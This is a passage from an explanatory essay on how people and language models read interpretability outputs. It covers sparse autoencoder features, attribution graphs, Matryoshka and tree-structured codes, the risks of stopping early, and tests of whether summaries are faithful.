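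Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload causes the effect. But the last experiment used only the two-fact model, so two visible weights were enough to produce it, and the number of facts did not strongly affect whether people noticed errors. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) likewise found no evidence that the number of features affects people's ability to identify the more accurate model. Longer explanations reliably take more time, but the evidence that they worsen judgement is mixed and comes mostly from people with little experience of machine learning reading very simple explanations.

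### People who read SAE features

No one seems to have run a controlled study with SAE features or attribution graphs yet. The closest is a pilot in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026). Five PhD students spent half an hour exploring a news classifier through an SAE with 6,144 features, eight of which were active on each token. Their tool ranked features by their relation to the classifier's answers, so the students could, for example, start with features that often occurred in technology articles misclassified as business news.

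The students found the rankings helpful, but they asked for whole articles instead of snippets, and most wanted a list of all the features active on a text. The snippets could also be misleading, because a feature's activations sometimes depended on words outside the snippet and changed when someone copied the snippet into the tool. The pilot had only five participants and no control group, so it can't show whether the tool improved anyone's understanding. But it suggests that trained readers want to decide for themselves what to skip.

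Reading an attribution graph takes much longer than the rule lists suggest. At six seconds per concept, a graph with 55 nodes would take five and a half minutes. According to an estimate in a Neuronpedia podcast, an experienced researcher needs about two hours for one prompt. Much of that time goes into working out what the features mean and which ones belong together.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) presents a method that automates part of this work by testing features on short prompts and grouping those that respond similarly. On five prompts, selecting and grouping features lowered the average completeness score from 0.90 to 0.83 and the average replacement score from 0.70 to 0.54. The smaller graphs still account for most of each node's direct input, but noticeably fewer complete paths from the prompt to the output.

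Better presentation may also make a long explanation feel easier without making it faster to use. *ReTrace* (2025) compared two structured views of a language model's written reasoning with the raw text. One view lowered participants' median reported workload from 20.5 to 12.5, but neither significantly changed how long the tasks took.

### Explanations with a usable beginning

An explanation that is longer than anyone wants to read can still help if its beginning is useful by itself. In a progressive code, the first few features give a rough reconstruction and the later ones refine it. According to Ayonrinde, this is one of the advantages of TopK that SAEs with a variable number of features can keep.

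Take the two inputs from the discussion of thresholds. The simple one had contributions of 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the complex one had 3, 3, 2 and 2. If readers start with the largest contribution, they get this far:

| Features read | Simple input explained | Complex input explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | 98% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Someone with time for only two features can read two in each case and see that they leave out 5% of the first activation and 40% of the second. The full explanation can still have as many features as the input needs.

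This works perfectly when features are at right angles, because the best pair always includes the best single feature. It can fail when features overlap. Suppose an activation is $(1, 1, 0)$, and the dictionary contains A $= (1, 0, 0)$, B $= (0, 1, 0)$ and a blurred mixture M, which points along $(1, 1, 0.5)$. The best single feature is M, which leaves an error of 0.22, compared with 1 for A or B. The best pair is A and B, which leaves no error. A reader who starts with M and adds A still has an error of 0.2. Because the best pair leaves out the best single feature, no fixed order is ideal for both a reader who can use one feature and a reader who can use two.

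Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put the dictionary itself in order. Their training adds up the reconstruction errors for several dictionary sizes:

$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only those active features that are among the first $m$ in the dictionary. The sizes might be 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000. The first 2,000 features have to reconstruct every activation without help from the rest, so training favours broad concepts such as "animal" there and leaves "penguin" for later. This also discourages the absorption described earlier, because "starts with S" can't rely on a later "snake" feature to supply the first letter.

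Readers who use only the first part of the dictionary therefore get a more general explanation, but its length can still vary with the number of active features in that part. To limit the length as well, they would need to rank those features for each input.

### "Animal", then "bird"

A tree makes the order from general to specific explicit. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe a code that first states whether "animal" is active and mentions "bird" only if it is. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two concepts, and $p_{B\mid A}$ is the share of animals that are birds, the average length is

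$$H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_{B\mid A}).$$

They compare this with an ordinary SAE that has one feature for birds and another for all other animals, which takes $H(p_B) + H(p_A - p_B)$ bits. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird:

| Code | Bits per input | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 1.008 | 0.25 |
| "Bird" and "other animal" | 0.896 | 0.20 |
| "Animal", then "bird" if there is an animal | 0.884 | 0.25 |

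(The paper gives the tree's L0 as $p_A + p_{B\mid A}$, which would be 0.45 here. This is probably a slip, since "bird" is active on only 5% of all inputs.)

Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the tree's code is always shorter than the ordinary SAE's, but in this example it saves only 1.3%. It saves 12% compared with coding "animal" and "bird" separately. Trees can save more when several active features belong to the same branch. In a dictionary of 16,384 features arranged as 128 branches of 128, naming three features separately takes 42 bits. If they share a branch, naming the branch once and then its three members takes 28 bits, plus a few more to indicate how many members there are.

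The main benefit for a person is probably that "animal" is a familiar concept and a sensible place to stop. A branch of arbitrary features wouldn't have this advantage, however few bits it took.

### What a reader misses by stopping early

A reader who stops at "animal" has an explanation that is vague but not wrong, but in other cases stopping early can make the explanation wrong. Suppose a model decides whether something can fly using the features "animal", "bird" and "penguin". A reader who stops at "bird" will expect the model to answer "yes", but it answers "no" because of "penguin". The last feature reverses the explanation instead of refining it, like the rare mechanism B in the previous section.

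Ordering features by strength makes this more likely, because an exception can depend on a weak feature. Ordering them by their effect on the output would move "penguin" earlier in the list, but a reader could still stop after reading only one of two features whose effects cancel out. The very small circuits in Elimadi's experiments had a similar problem.

Progressive explanations can therefore let a reader with a fixed capacity use an explanation whose length varies, but only if someone checks whether the unread part changes the conclusion. A computer could do this by testing the model with only the parts read so far and comparing its answer with the original. If the answers differed, the display could warn the reader before they stopped. The apartment experiments give some reason to think a warning would help, since pointing out the unusual layout improved people's judgement more than showing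 them the weights did.

### Language models as readers

A language model can read thousands of features and summarize them for a person. The full explanation can then be any length, but the summary can be unfaithful to it.

The first risk is that a feature's label can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic explanation that said the feature was active on every "stop" scored highly, because the scoring mainly rewarded finding the cases where the feature was active. If a text contained 1,000 uses of "stop" and the feature was active on 50, that label would cover all 50 but be wrong about the other 950. They note that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

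They also tested how much of an SAE's reconstruction is preserved when explanations replace the features. For every feature in a GPT-2 SAE, an automatic method wrote a short pattern of tokens, such as a phrase with a gap in it. They then ran GPT-2 with activations predicted from these patterns instead of the real ones. In the best case, GPT-2 did better than a model that predicts each token from only the previous token, but the patterns left most of the SAE's reconstruction unexplained. Token patterns are much cruder than English labels, so a good language model predicting activations from such labels would probably do better. The test is still useful because it measures the explanation a person would read, not just the features behind it.

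The patterns worked best for SAEs with large dictionaries and few active features. But up to a point, increasing the number of active features ($k$) produced features that affected fewer output tokens. So the features that are easiest to label aren't necessarily the ones with the simplest effects.

Summaries lose far more information than labels do. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-word summary contains about 1,000 bits. Listing the features for a single GPT-2 token took up to 1,405 bits. A summary of a whole graph therefore has to leave out nearly everything, and what it keeps depends on the language model that writes it.

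A language model that summarizes a graph may add things the graph doesn't contain. Its training text covers how people usually add 36 and 59, so it might describe carrying the one instead of the parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph. A researcher could test for this by swapping some of the graph's edges and asking for a new summary. If the summary hardly changed, the language model probably based it on the labels and the prompt rather than on the connections.

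In a stricter test, a second reader, human or machine, who hasn't seen the graph would use the summary to predict how removing a particular feature would change the model's output. The researcher would then remove the feature and check. If another reader predicted the effects of the same removals from the full graph, the difference in their accuracy would show how much the summary had lost.
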